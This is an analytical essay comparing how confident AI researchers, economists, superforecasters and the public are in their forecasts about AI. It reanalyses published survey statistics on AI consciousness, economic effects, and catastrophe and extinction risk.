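The researchers were on average 0.8 points less confident than the public (p = 0.62). The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 points less confident to 2.3 points more confident, so the data are hard to reconcile with a larger gap in either direction. Even a 4-point gap would be small, since a randomly chosen researcher would still be more confident than a randomly chosen member of the public about 46% of the time. The groups count as equally confident under an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

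However, the ratings may contain a lot of noise. If everyone had picked a number at random, the standard deviation would be 29 and the middle half of answers would run from 25 to 75, which is close to the spread in both groups. People may differ that much in how sure they are. But if half of each group answered carelessly, a real gap of 6 points among the others would shrink to 3 in the overall results.

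### The same respondents' forecasts

Researchers and the public had similar timelines, but they disagreed about whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that this will never happen, compared with 25% for the median member of the public. The means were 28.7% and 37.1%, a gap of 8.4 points with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 12.3. This gap remained significant after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The survey was therefore large enough to detect a moderate difference on a scale from 0 to 100, but it showed no such difference in confidence between the two groups.

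The stated probabilities also provide a second measure of confidence, because the published means and standard deviations show how extreme they were. For any set of answers, the average squared distance from 50% is

(standard deviation)² + (mean − 50)²

For the researchers' answers about "never", this is 33.21² + 21.33², or about 1,558. The square root, 39.5 points, is a typical distance from 50%. The table gives the same calculation for both groups and for the three dates that about half the respondents saw.

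| Claim | Median, researchers | Median, public | Typical distance from 50%, researchers | Typical distance from 50%, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% | 43.7 | 41.2 |
| One will exist in 2034 | 25% | 30% | 35.5 | 34.5 |
| One will exist in 2100 | 70% | 60% | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| None will ever exist | 10% | 25% | 39.5 | 38.9 |

The groups are within 3 points of each other on every row. This is true even for "never", where the researchers' median (10%) is further from 50% than the public's (25%), because the public's answers were more spread out and a quarter of them were 70% or higher. On this subject, both the extremity of the answers and the self-ratings suggest that the researchers and the public were about equally confident.

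Both groups also gave fairly extreme probabilities but said they were only somewhat confident, which makes sense if they thought an hour's reading might change their estimates a lot.

### Experts in AI, but perhaps not in this question

AI researchers seem to have recognized that expertise in AI may not be enough to determine whether an AI system has subjective experience. When Dreksler and colleagues asked them whose expertise matters for this question, 77% rated technical AI experts as very or extremely important, and 75% said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists. The researchers and the public may have been equally confident because neither group knew much about consciousness. Researchers might still be more confident than the public about next year's benchmark scores.

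An older survey suggests that AI experts see a slight difference between expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting its future. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports forecasts collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 experts, including conference participants and highly cited authors. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.3 on average and their expertise in the forecasting questions at 5.9. Müller and Bostrom did not ask how sure the experts were of their forecasts, so the ratings can't show whether people who felt more expert also felt more certain.

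### "Not sure" answers in the Pew survey

The share of people who decline to make a forecast is a cruder measure of confidence, but it covers many more claims. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits mainly by writing to random addresses. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the US who had written papers for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences and confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

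Both groups could answer "not sure" to 28 questions about AI's future effects, most of them about the next 20 years. About half of each group saw each question about a particular occupation or area of life.

| Claim | "Not sure", public | "Not sure", experts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the environment | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Whether AI will harm or benefit you personally | 33% | 9% | 24 |
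| Jobs for mental health therapists | 26% | 6% | 20 |
| Effect on the economy | 22% | 4% | 18 |
| Jobs for lawyers | 23% | 6% | 17 |
| Effect on school education | 19% | 3% | 16 |
| Jobs for medical doctors | 21% | 5% | 16 |
| Jobs for teachers | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| Jobs for truck drivers | 21% | 5% | 16 |
| Effect on medical care | 17% | 2% | 15 |
| Effect on personal relationships | 24% | 9% | 15 |
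| Effect on elections | 23% | 9% | 14 |
| Jobs for musicians | 20% | 6% | 14 |
| Effect on arts and entertainment | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| Jobs for software engineers | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| Jobs for journalists | 19% | 6% | 13 |
| AI will make humans more productive | 13% | 1% | 12 |
| Effect on how people do their jobs | 13% | 1% | 12 |
| Effect on the criminal justice system | 28% | 16% | 12 |
| Effect on the news people get | 16% | 4% | 12 |
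| Jobs for cashiers | 13% | 2% | 11 |
| Overall effect on the US | 16% | 6% | 10 |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 14% | 4% | 10 |
| AI will make humans happier | 17% | 7% | 10 |
| AI will think on its own | 14% | 5% | 9 |
| Jobs for factory workers | 13% | 5% | 8 |
| Whether you will ever trust AI with important decisions | 23% | 15% | 8 |
| Number of jobs in the US | 16% | 10% | 6 |

The experts chose "not sure" less often than the public on all 28 claims, averaging about 6% compared with nearly 20%. Even the smallest difference, 6 percentage points, is about five times its standard error. The size of the difference depends on the claim and on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a ratio. Criminal justice and productivity both show a difference of 12 points, but the public was less than twice as likely as the experts to be unsure about criminal justice and roughly 13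 times as likely to be unsure about productivity.

### Low confidence or low interest

The survey answers suggest that some people say "not sure" because they have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, and others because they have never thought about the matter and want to finish the survey.

The share of the public answering "not sure" ranged from 13% for cashiers' jobs to 33% for the personal effects of AI. Boredom alone presumably wouldn't explain this range, since bored people would choose "not sure" about equally often whatever the claim. The public and the experts also tended to be unsure about the same things. Across the 28 claims, the correlation between the two groups' "not sure" shares is about 0.57, and criminal justice is near the top for both.

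But the public was also unsure about matters that require no forecast. McClain and colleagues report that 26% of US adults, compared with 4% of the experts, were not sure whether they were comfortable with the amount of control they had over AI in their own lives. The experts were probably surer because they had already thought about the subject, since they could hardly know more about other people's comfort than those people did.

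Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people surer about it. The share of US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024. In November 2021 and again in August 2024, Pew Research Center asked how well AI designers take account of the views of men, women and four racial and ethnic groups. Both times, between 37% and 44% of the public answered "not sure" for each group, and no group's figure changed by more than one percentage point. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that in June 2025, 16% to 20% of US adults were still unsure how AI would affect abilities such as creative thinking and problem solving, although 95% had heard at least a little about it.

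The available answers can also affect how many people say they are not sure. In the 2024 survey, people could say that AI's effect on the US would be equally positive and negative. A third of the public chose this, and 16% were not sure. The question about personal effects offered only harm, benefit and "not sure", and 33% of the public chose "not sure". Some of them may have been quite confident that AI would help and harm them equally.

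### Choosing the strongest answers

Experts were more willing to answer, but they weren't always more willing to choose the strongest answers. Four of the questions had a scale from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely". The shares of people who chose either end of it were:

| AI will | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Make humans more productive | 40% | 21% |
| Think on its own | 29% | 25% |
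| Cause major harm to humans | 14% | 18% |
| Make humans happier | 12% | 19% |

By this measure, the experts were much more confident about productivity and less confident about harm and happiness. Excluding "not sure" answers shrinks the difference on independent thought to about 2 points but doesn't change the direction of the other three differences. The confidence gap can therefore run in the same direction on every claim when researchers count "not sure" answers, but vary in direction between claims when they count strong answers.

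"Not sure" answers can also exaggerate how much experts and the public disagree about AI's effects. For example, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) charts Pew's finding that 84% of experts and 44% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care. Excluding everyone who was not sure raises these shares to about 86% and 53% and reduces the difference from 40 points to 33.

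### Why the two surveys differ

The experts seemed more confident than the public in Pew's survey but not in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Differences in sex or age don't explain Pew's result, at least on the question about personal effects. Among men, 7% of the experts and 29% of the public were not sure. The shares were 13% and 38% among women, and 6% and 26% among people under 30.

The difference between men and women could affect the slider ratings, though. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 85% of the researchers were men, compared with 48% of the public. If men also give higher confidence ratings, the larger share of men raises the researchers' average, and the researchers might be slightly less confident than members of the public of the same sex.

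The surveys might also disagree because slider ratings and "not sure" answers are different measures. But Dreksler and colleagues offered "I don't know" on some other questions, and the researchers they surveyed chose it about as often as the public did. When asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous than those without, 8% of the researchers and 7% of the public said they didn't know. When asked whether such systems could behave more morally, 12.5% of the researchers and 10% of the public said so.

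Dreksler and colleagues' survey had an unusual subject, subjective experience in AI, which may explain part of the difference. But the experts in Pew's survey were less often unsure even about whether AI will think on its own, which is probably the claim in that survey closest to subjective experience.

The two samples of the public were also very different. In Dreksler and colleagues' US sample, only about one in ten adults had never used AI tools such as chatbots and image generators. In Pew's sample, three months later, only about a third had ever used a chatbot. People who take online surveys for pay probably know more about AI than the average adult and are more used to answering questions about it, so comparing them with researchers could hide a gap between researchers and the wider public.

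### What a confidence rating cannot show

People who are equally sure can still give different ratings. If researchers use phrases such as "very confident" more strictly than the public does, they could be surer of their forecasts even though the two groups' average ratings are equal.

Another of Dreksler and colleagues' questions provides a weak check on whether one group habitually gave higher numbers for the same degree of confidence. Using the same phrases and percentages, respondents said how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The researchers averaged 60.2 and the public 61.9. A habit of giving higher numbers would probably have raised one group's average here too, unless the groups' moral views happened to cancel it out.

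The slider also used percentages and came right after a question that asked for a probability in percent, so some people may have given the chance that such a system will exist instead of their confidence in that estimate. Each person also gave only one confidence rating for several estimates. A researcher who is almost certain that no AI system had subjective experience in 2024, but has little idea about 2100, might reasonably answer 90, 20 or anything in between.

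No outcome can show that a single confidence rating was too high. To test the ratings, researchers would have to collect them for many claims that resolve soon, then check whether forecasts rated 80 are more accurate than those rated 40. Subjective experience in AI systems is especially hard to test this way because people may never agree on whether any system has it. On average, the surveyed researchers gave a 55% chance that humans could tell whether a system had it, and the public gave 57%.

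Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess the typical answers of AI experts and the public, and could check these guesses immediately. When asked about the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will exist in 2034, the researchers' median guess of their own field's typical answer was 50%, but the actual figure was 25%. The public's median guess of its own typical answer was 40%, and the actual figure was 30%. Among respondents who guessed the year at which the chance would reach 50%, each group's median guess about its own answer was almost exactly right.

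## Forecast ranges given by experts, superforecasters and the public

A forecast range has a unit, such as years or percentage points, and can be checked against outcomes, unlike a confidence rating. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and their colleagues have asked experts, superforecasters and the public for ranges on the same questions about AI, both in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and in a separate survey about AI's economic effects.

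### The panel

The institute launched the panel in June 2025, and each monthly survey has five or six forecasting questions. Murphy and colleagues cover the first three surveys, in which 60 superforecasters took part alongside the 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the industry employees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The groups received different pay and put in different amounts of time:

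| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |

Superforecasters worked twice as long as experts for half the pay. They also wrote longer explanations, 47% of which ran to over 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The extra time could affect a comparison of ranges, because people who think for longer may think of more ways to be wrong and widen their ranges.

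### Uncertainty and disagreement among the panel's experts

The split between the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement was 49% to 51% across all the questions that asked for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

Experts' individual uncertainty can grow even as its share of the variance in their pooled forecast falls. This happened in their forecasts of the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, and individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of the uncertainty share gives a typical individual spread of about 4.6 points for 2025 and 16 points for 2030. Experts were therefore much less sure about 2030, and the uncertainty share fell only because disagreement among them grew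 even faster.

Some experts explained why their ranges were wide. One wrote that "predicting when such breakthroughs come is notoriously difficult, hence broad confidence intervals". Comparing experts with the public would require the widths of individual ranges, but Murphy and colleagues left analysis of those widths to future work.

### Partial comparisons from later panel surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of later surveys mostly compare the groups' medians, but two questions allow a rough comparison of ranges. In late 2025, the institute asked when there would first be three companies worth at least $10 billion each with no more than five employees each. The median forecaster in each group gave a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. The dates for a 50% chance were 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. The gap between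 the 5% and 50% dates was therefore shortest for the public and longest for superforecasters, but the difference was only two years.

The other question was about the first AI-driven event to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming such an event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The two groups seem equally sure, at least about the earlier half of their ranges.

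The width of the forecast ranges depended much more on the subject of the question than on the group answering it. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034, a range of six years. For artificial general intelligence, the corresponding dates were 2039 and 2065, a range of 26 years.

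### The survey on economic effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for wider ranges and published enough detail to compare the groups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The AI experts were 27 people who worked at companies that develop or apply frontier AI models and 25 AI policy researchers, mostly from think tanks. The economists had doctorates and either met a citation threshold or worked at a leading institution.

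The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, for up to ten hours, while members of the public received a flat $30, later raised to $40. Extra prizes went to the best written explanations, so nobody earned more by giving a well-calibrated range. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey.

Participants gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of five outcomes for 2030 and 2050. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% interval. The outcomes were annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the labor force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), median household income, the unemployment rate and the share of wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

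Participants gave one set of percentiles for what they expected to happen and another for what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. As on the panel, the question was about how experts would later judge the state of AI, the wording that titotal criticized.

Every group's median forecast for GDP growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, so it is reasonable to compare their ranges in percentage points.

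### An estimate of each group's typical spread

Karger and colleagues published the standard deviation of each group's pooled forecasts and the share of the variance that came from individual uncertainty. These figures allow an approximate calculation of how unsure a group's members were, which the researchers did not make themselves:

typical spread = total standard deviation × √(within-forecaster share)

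In forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, the typical individual spread was about 8% narrower for AI experts than for the public. The total standard deviation of the experts' forecasts was 1.505 percentage points. Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 79.7% of the variance, and their uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for another 5.5%, so their typical spread is 1.505 × √0.852, or 1.39 points. The same calculation for the public gives 1.675 × √0.818, or 1.51 points.

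The table gives the same estimate for all ten combinations of outcome and year. Spreads are in percentage points, except those for income.

| Claim | AI experts | Economists | Superforecasters | Public | AI experts compared with public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 8% narrower |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1% narrower |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 33% wider |
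| Labor force participation, 2050 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1% wider |
| Household income, 2030 | $9,000 | $10,200 | $7,500 | $8,700 | 4% wider |
| Household income, 2050 | $15,400 | $13,500 | $13,700 | $13,100 | 18% wider |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 23% wider |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 18% wider |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2030 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3% narrower |
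| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 12% wider |

AI experts were more confident than the public about GDP growth and about wealth in 2030, but less confident about the other seven claims. Four of the ten differences are under 5%, too small to mean much.

These questions are about the economy, so people who build AI systems may know little more than the public about some of them. Economists are more plausibly the experts here, but they weren't more confident than the public overall either. They were more confident about GDP growth and wealth in 2030 and less confident about the other eight claims, with the largest difference again on participation in 2030.

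Superforecasters gave narrower ranges than AI experts on eight of the ten claims and nearly identical ranges on the other two. Their ranges were narrower than the public's on five claims, four of which were forecasts for 2030, and wider on the other five.

For participation in 2050, the typical individual spread is 4.2 points among both AI experts and the public. The total standard deviation is 6.9 points among the experts and 5.4 among the public, which on its own would make the experts look much less sure. The whole difference comes from disagreement within each group, which accounts for 62% of the experts' variance and 41% of the public's.

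Every group's pooled forecasts were more spread out for a world with rapid AI progress. Among economists, for example, the standard deviation for GDP growth to 2030 rose from 1.5 to 2.0 points. A similar calculation suggests that rapid progress would not much change how AI experts and the public compare on participation in 2030, with a typical spread of 4.1 points for the experts and 2.9 for the public.

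### How much the estimates can bear

The formula introduces a small error because the published split uses a group's average forecast for each scenario instead of each person's own. In Karger and colleagues' example with two imaginary forecasters, the exact spread is 2.32 points, while the formula gives 2.28.

Chance is a larger concern. Nobody has published a significance test for these spreads, and a proper one would need the individual answers. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that, within each group, the standard deviation of people's variances is about as large as the average variance. A spread estimated from 36 AI experts would then have a standard error of about 8%, and one from 170 members of the public about 4%, so differences of less than about 18% could easily be noise. On that assumption, only the differences for participation and unemployment in 2030 are clearly larger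 than noise, while those for income and unemployment in 2050 are borderline.

AI experts were less sure on seven of the ten claims, but that also isn't strong evidence that they are generally less sure. If a coin toss decided which group was less sure on each claim, one group or the other would be less sure on at least seven about a third of the time. The real claims also aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. The same people answered all of them, and someone who gives a wide range for unemployment in 2030 will probably give one for 2050 too.

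The researchers also had to drop many forecasts, and not at random. They asked for ranges overall and under rapid progress, then worked out what each person must believe about a world without rapid progress. If p is the person's probability of rapid progress, V stands for a variance and m for a mean, the forecasts have to satisfy

V(overall) = p·V(rapid) + (1 − p)·V(other) + p(1 − p)·[m(rapid) − m(other)]²

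Suppose Ben gives rapid progress a 40% chance. His standard deviation for GDP growth is 2 points if rapid progress happens, but 1 point overall. The first term on the right is then 0.4 × 2², or 1.6, which exceeds his overall variance of 1. V(other) would have to be negative, which is impossible, so the researchers would leave Ben out.

Depending on the claim, they dropped 22% to 42% of the public's forecasts for this reason, compared with 10% to 30% of the AI experts' and at most 17% of the superforecasters'. People fail the test when their overall range is too narrow to fit what they say about rapid progress. Dropping their forecasts probably removes some of the most confident ones, especially from the public. The public may therefore have been more confident than the table suggests.

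The test also removes people who think rapid progress is likely. Judging by the published figures, the AI experts who remained in the analysis of GDP growth to 2030 gave rapid progress an average chance of about 10%, compared with 16% among all AI experts. The table may therefore leave out some of the AI experts who most expected AI to transform the economy.

The results also depend on the fitted curves. Karger and colleagues used normal curves for GDP growth, gamma curves for income and beta curves for the three percentages. They also capped GDP growth at 10% when they calculated variances, so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%, so the cap may have narrowed the experts' estimated spread for GDP growth, one of the few outcomes where they appear surer than the public.

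A minority of very unsure people probably accounts for much of the public's spread on GDP growth to 2030. The public's median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 3.9%. On a normal curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, well below the 1.51 in the table.

### The panel's answers to the same questions

In February 2026, the panel answered a shorter version of the survey, with questions about GDP growth, participation and wealth. The respondents were 231 experts, about 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. The experts included 126 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 54 economists and 51 computer scientists.

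The published percentiles allow a second comparison without fitted curves. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each group's median 10th percentile and median 90th percentile. For the panel, "AI experts" means the 126 experts from companies and policy organizations, who are most like the AI experts in the first survey.

| Claim | First survey: AI experts | First survey: superforecasters | First survey: public | Panel: AI experts | Panel: superforecasters | Panel: public |
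|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Participation, 2030 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Participation, 2050 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Wealth, 2030 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Wealth, 2050 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

These distances only approximate the typical person's range, because the median lower and upper values may come from different people. But a few very wide ranges have little effect on them.

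For 2030, AI experts' ranges on all three claims were wider than the public's in the first survey but slightly narrower on the panel. In the first survey, their ranges were wider even for GDP growth, where the variance calculation had made them look more certain. The largest difference in the earlier table, on participation in 2030, shrank and changed direction.

In both surveys, AI experts gave wider ranges than the public for participation and wealth in 2050. For participation, their ranges were 59% wider in the first survey and 38% wider on the panel. The variance calculation showed almost no difference for participation, perhaps because a minority of the public gave very wide ranges. For GDP growth in 2050, the two groups gave almost the same ranges in both surveys.

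AI experts had wider ranges than the public for workforce participation and wealth in 2050, apparently because they put more weight on large economic disruption. For participation, both groups on the panel had a median 90th percentile of 64.3%, but the median 10th percentile was 53.8% among AI experts and 56.7% among the public. The extra width is therefore all at the low end, where AI might push many people out of the workforce. For wealth, most of the extra width is at the high end, where the richest households would own far more than they do now.

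The AI experts may have been less sure about the economy because they had thought more about what AI could do to it, which is different from being unsure because they didn't know the subject. Their ranges might have been narrower than the public's if the question had been about AI itself, such as next year's benchmark scores.

The panel's computer scientists gave wider ranges than the public on all six claims, although the differences on GDP growth were only 0.1 points. For participation in 2030, their range was 9.4 points wide, compared with 7.6 for the public. They presumably knew more than the other panelists about how AI systems work and less than the economists about the labor market, and either difference could explain their wide ranges.

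Superforecasters' ranges changed the most between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts. They gave narrower ranges than AI experts for 2030 on all three claims in both surveys, but wider ranges for 2050 on participation and wealth. On the panel, their range for wealth grew from 8.0 points for 2030 to 13.6 for 2050, while the public's grew only from 9.4 to 10.4. The public's range for participation was 7.6 points wide for both years.

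The width of forecast ranges sometimes differed more between surveys than between groups. For GDP growth to 2030, AI experts' ranges were 1.4 points wider on the panel than in the first survey, and the public's were 1.8 points wider. Within each survey, these two groups differed by 0.3 points or less. The panel had different members and a shorter version of the survey, both of which could affect how wide a range people give.

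## Probabilities that experts and non-experts give to single AI events

Many of the most disputed claims about AI concern events that either happen or don't, such as a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Forecasters can only give a probability for such an event, not a range, and its distance from 50% shows how sure they are. But researchers usually publish just a median or an average for each group, and neither reliably shows how sure the group's members are.

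### Confident camps behind a median of 50%

Suppose five experts and five non-experts give the chance that the robot nurse will arrive by 2040:

| | Probabilities | Median | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2%, 5%, 50%, 95%, 98% | 50% | 37 points |
| Non-experts | 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% | 50% | 6 points |

Four of the five experts are nearly certain, two that the robot will arrive and two that it won't. Anyone who saw only the medians would miss this and think that both groups had no idea.

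To measure extremity, a researcher has to calculate each person's distance from 50% and then average those distances. If the researcher averages the answers first, answers on opposite sides of 50% cancel out. The average answer is then closer to 50% than people's answers are on average. The two measures are equal only when no one disagrees about which side of 50% is right.

Averaging a group's answers before measuring their distance from 50% can make the less confident group look more confident. If five non-experts all answer 70%, their average is 20 points from 50%. If three experts answer 90% and two answer 10%, their average is 58%, only 8 points from 50%, although each expert's answer is 40 points away.

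### Ratings of 71 possible developments

The survey by Brauner and colleagues has the same problem. It asked AI experts and the German public about 71 possible developments over the next ten years. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to scores from −100 to +100. These scores aren't probabilities, but their distance from the midpoint, zero, roughly measures how extreme an answer is.

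The researchers defined "expert" fairly loosely. They invited about 450 people from their own networks and from lists of recent authors and speakers, and kept those who reported at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year of work in the field. Of the 119 people they kept, 57 called themselves experts or recognized authorities, and most of the rest chose "well-informed".

The experts' average ratings varied more from claim to claim than the public's did. Across the 71 claims, the standard deviation of the averages was 39 points for the experts and 29 for the public. The experts' averages ran from −76 for AI destroying humanity to +91 for criminals misusing it, and the public's from −46 for AI improving relationships to +69 for self-driving cars. The experts gave higher averages on 50 claims and the public on 21. The largest gaps in each direction were:

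| Within ten years, AI | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −56.2 |
| Leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | 25.9 | −47.5 |
| Can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | −42.3 |
| Has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 | −41.0 |
| Supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87.4 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| Improves our health | 69.3 | 19.7 | 49.6 |
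| Prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 53.7 |
| Is humorous | 44.4 | −18.0 | 62.4 |

Experts and non-experts can differ widely in these ratings and still be similarly confident. On loneliness, their averages were about equally far from the midpoint, in opposite directions. Both groups thought the destruction of humanity was unlikely, but the experts' average was much further from the midpoint.

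### Better discrimination or middling answers

Brauner and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that experts have a more nuanced view of AI's future. On this reading, experts know enough to tell likely developments from unlikely ones. But the public's averages might be close together because many people were unsure, or weren't paying attention, and gave answers near the middle.

Chance explains little of the difference in spread between experts and the public. Only about 25 experts rated each claim, so each of their averages has a standard error of roughly 11 points, compared with 4 for the public. This noise adds to the spread, but removing it only reduces the experts' standard deviation from 39 to about 37 and hardly changes the public's.

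The individual ratings are more revealing. Brauner and colleagues report standard deviations of 67.4 for the experts and 66.7 for the public, which are so large that they almost certainly describe single answers rather than each person's average. Combining them with the overall means, in the same way as for the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, gives a typical distance from the midpoint:

| Typical distance from the midpoint | Experts | Public |
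|---|---|---|
| Group averages for each claim | 46 | 32 |
| Individual answers | 72 | 68 |

Individual experts gave only slightly more extreme answers than individual members of the public, a much smaller difference than the groups' averages suggest. The public can't have mostly chosen the two middle options, since those are only 20 points from the midpoint. Its averages were moderate because answers on opposite sides of the midpoint canceled each other out.

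Some of the public's answers may have been careless, though. Clicking at random on this scale would also produce a typical distance of 68 points, and random answers pull a group's averages toward zero. If about 23% of the public had answered at random, and everyone else had distinguished between claims as sharply as the experts, the public's averages would be spread about as widely as they were. That share would be high, since the researchers had already removed people who rushed, failed an attention check or didn't finish, but it is possible. Participants earned about one euro and typically took under ten minutes to give 75 ratings and answer other questions, although the experts were about as quick.

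But careless answers can't be the whole explanation, because random clicking can only move an average toward the midpoint, not past it. On 16 claims, the two groups' averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint. On 19, the public's average was further from the midpoint than the experts'. For example, the experts' average on whether AI will help people have better relationships was zero, while the public's was −46. Members of the public evidently shared firm views of their own on some of these claims.

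The scale may also have made unsure people look surer than they were. Brauner and colleagues deliberately left out a middle answer to encourage people to decide, so anyone who would have chosen it had to lean one way. When a recent Pew survey offered a middle answer to a question about concern and excitement over AI, 37% of respondents took it, as Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

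As a group, the experts separated the claims more sharply than the non-experts did, mostly because they agreed more about which claims were likely. It won't be clear until the 2030s whether they separated them correctly. People who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may also share the same mistakes.

### AI catastrophe and extinction

A median is a much better guide to confidence when nearly everyone's forecast is on the same side of 50%. This was the case in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released.

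Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction, which the organizers defined to include a fall in population to below 5,000. The table also lists the entropy of each median, and lower entropy means more confidence.

| By 2100 | Median, AI experts | Median, superforecasters | Entropy, AI experts | Entropy, superforecasters |
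|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 0.53 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 0.19 bits | 0.04 bits |

The medians of experts on other risks fell between those of the AI experts and the superforecasters.

The superforecasters were more confident than the AI experts on both claims, although they knew less about AI. Someone who gives extinction a 0.38% chance is 99.62% sure that it won't happen. Of 1,000 independent events given that probability, about four should happen, compared with 30 if the probability is 3%. For the AI experts to have been more confident about extinction, about half of them would have had to be almost completely certain that it would happen or that it wouldn't.

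The AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. For very small probabilities, this ratio is more informative than distance from 50%, which barely shows the difference because the two medians are 47 and 49.6 points away.

A very low probability can also come from someone who is quite unsure about the details. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that five things would have to go wrong in sequence for AI to cause extinction. Anna gives each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and arrives at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Ben gives each step a one-in-three chance and arrives at about 0.4%. These figures are close to the medians of the two groups in the tournament. Neither Anna nor Ben is sure about any single step, yet both are confident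 that the whole sequence won't happen. How extreme a person's forecasts look therefore depends on whether the researcher asks about the steps or the outcome.

People also find it hard to estimate very small probabilities, as the experiment with college graduates showed. Superforecasters are more used to distinguishing 0.4% from 3%, so part of the gap may reflect skill with small probabilities rather than a different view of AI.

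### What months of argument changed

The organizers wanted to see whether the groups would persuade each other. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with people from their own group, and later joined teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. They could win prizes for good explanations. After four months, the forecasts had barely converged, and the largest remaining disagreement was about AI.

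This suggests another kind of confidence, trust in one's own judgment over other people's, which the extremity of a forecast doesn't measure. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance and learns that skilled forecasters give it 0.38% could reasonably conclude that both estimates deserve some weight. If each group had taken the geometric mean of the two medians, both would have ended up near 1%. Instead, each group mostly stuck to its own judgment. The experts could cite their knowledge of AI, and the superforecasters could cite their forecasting records, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

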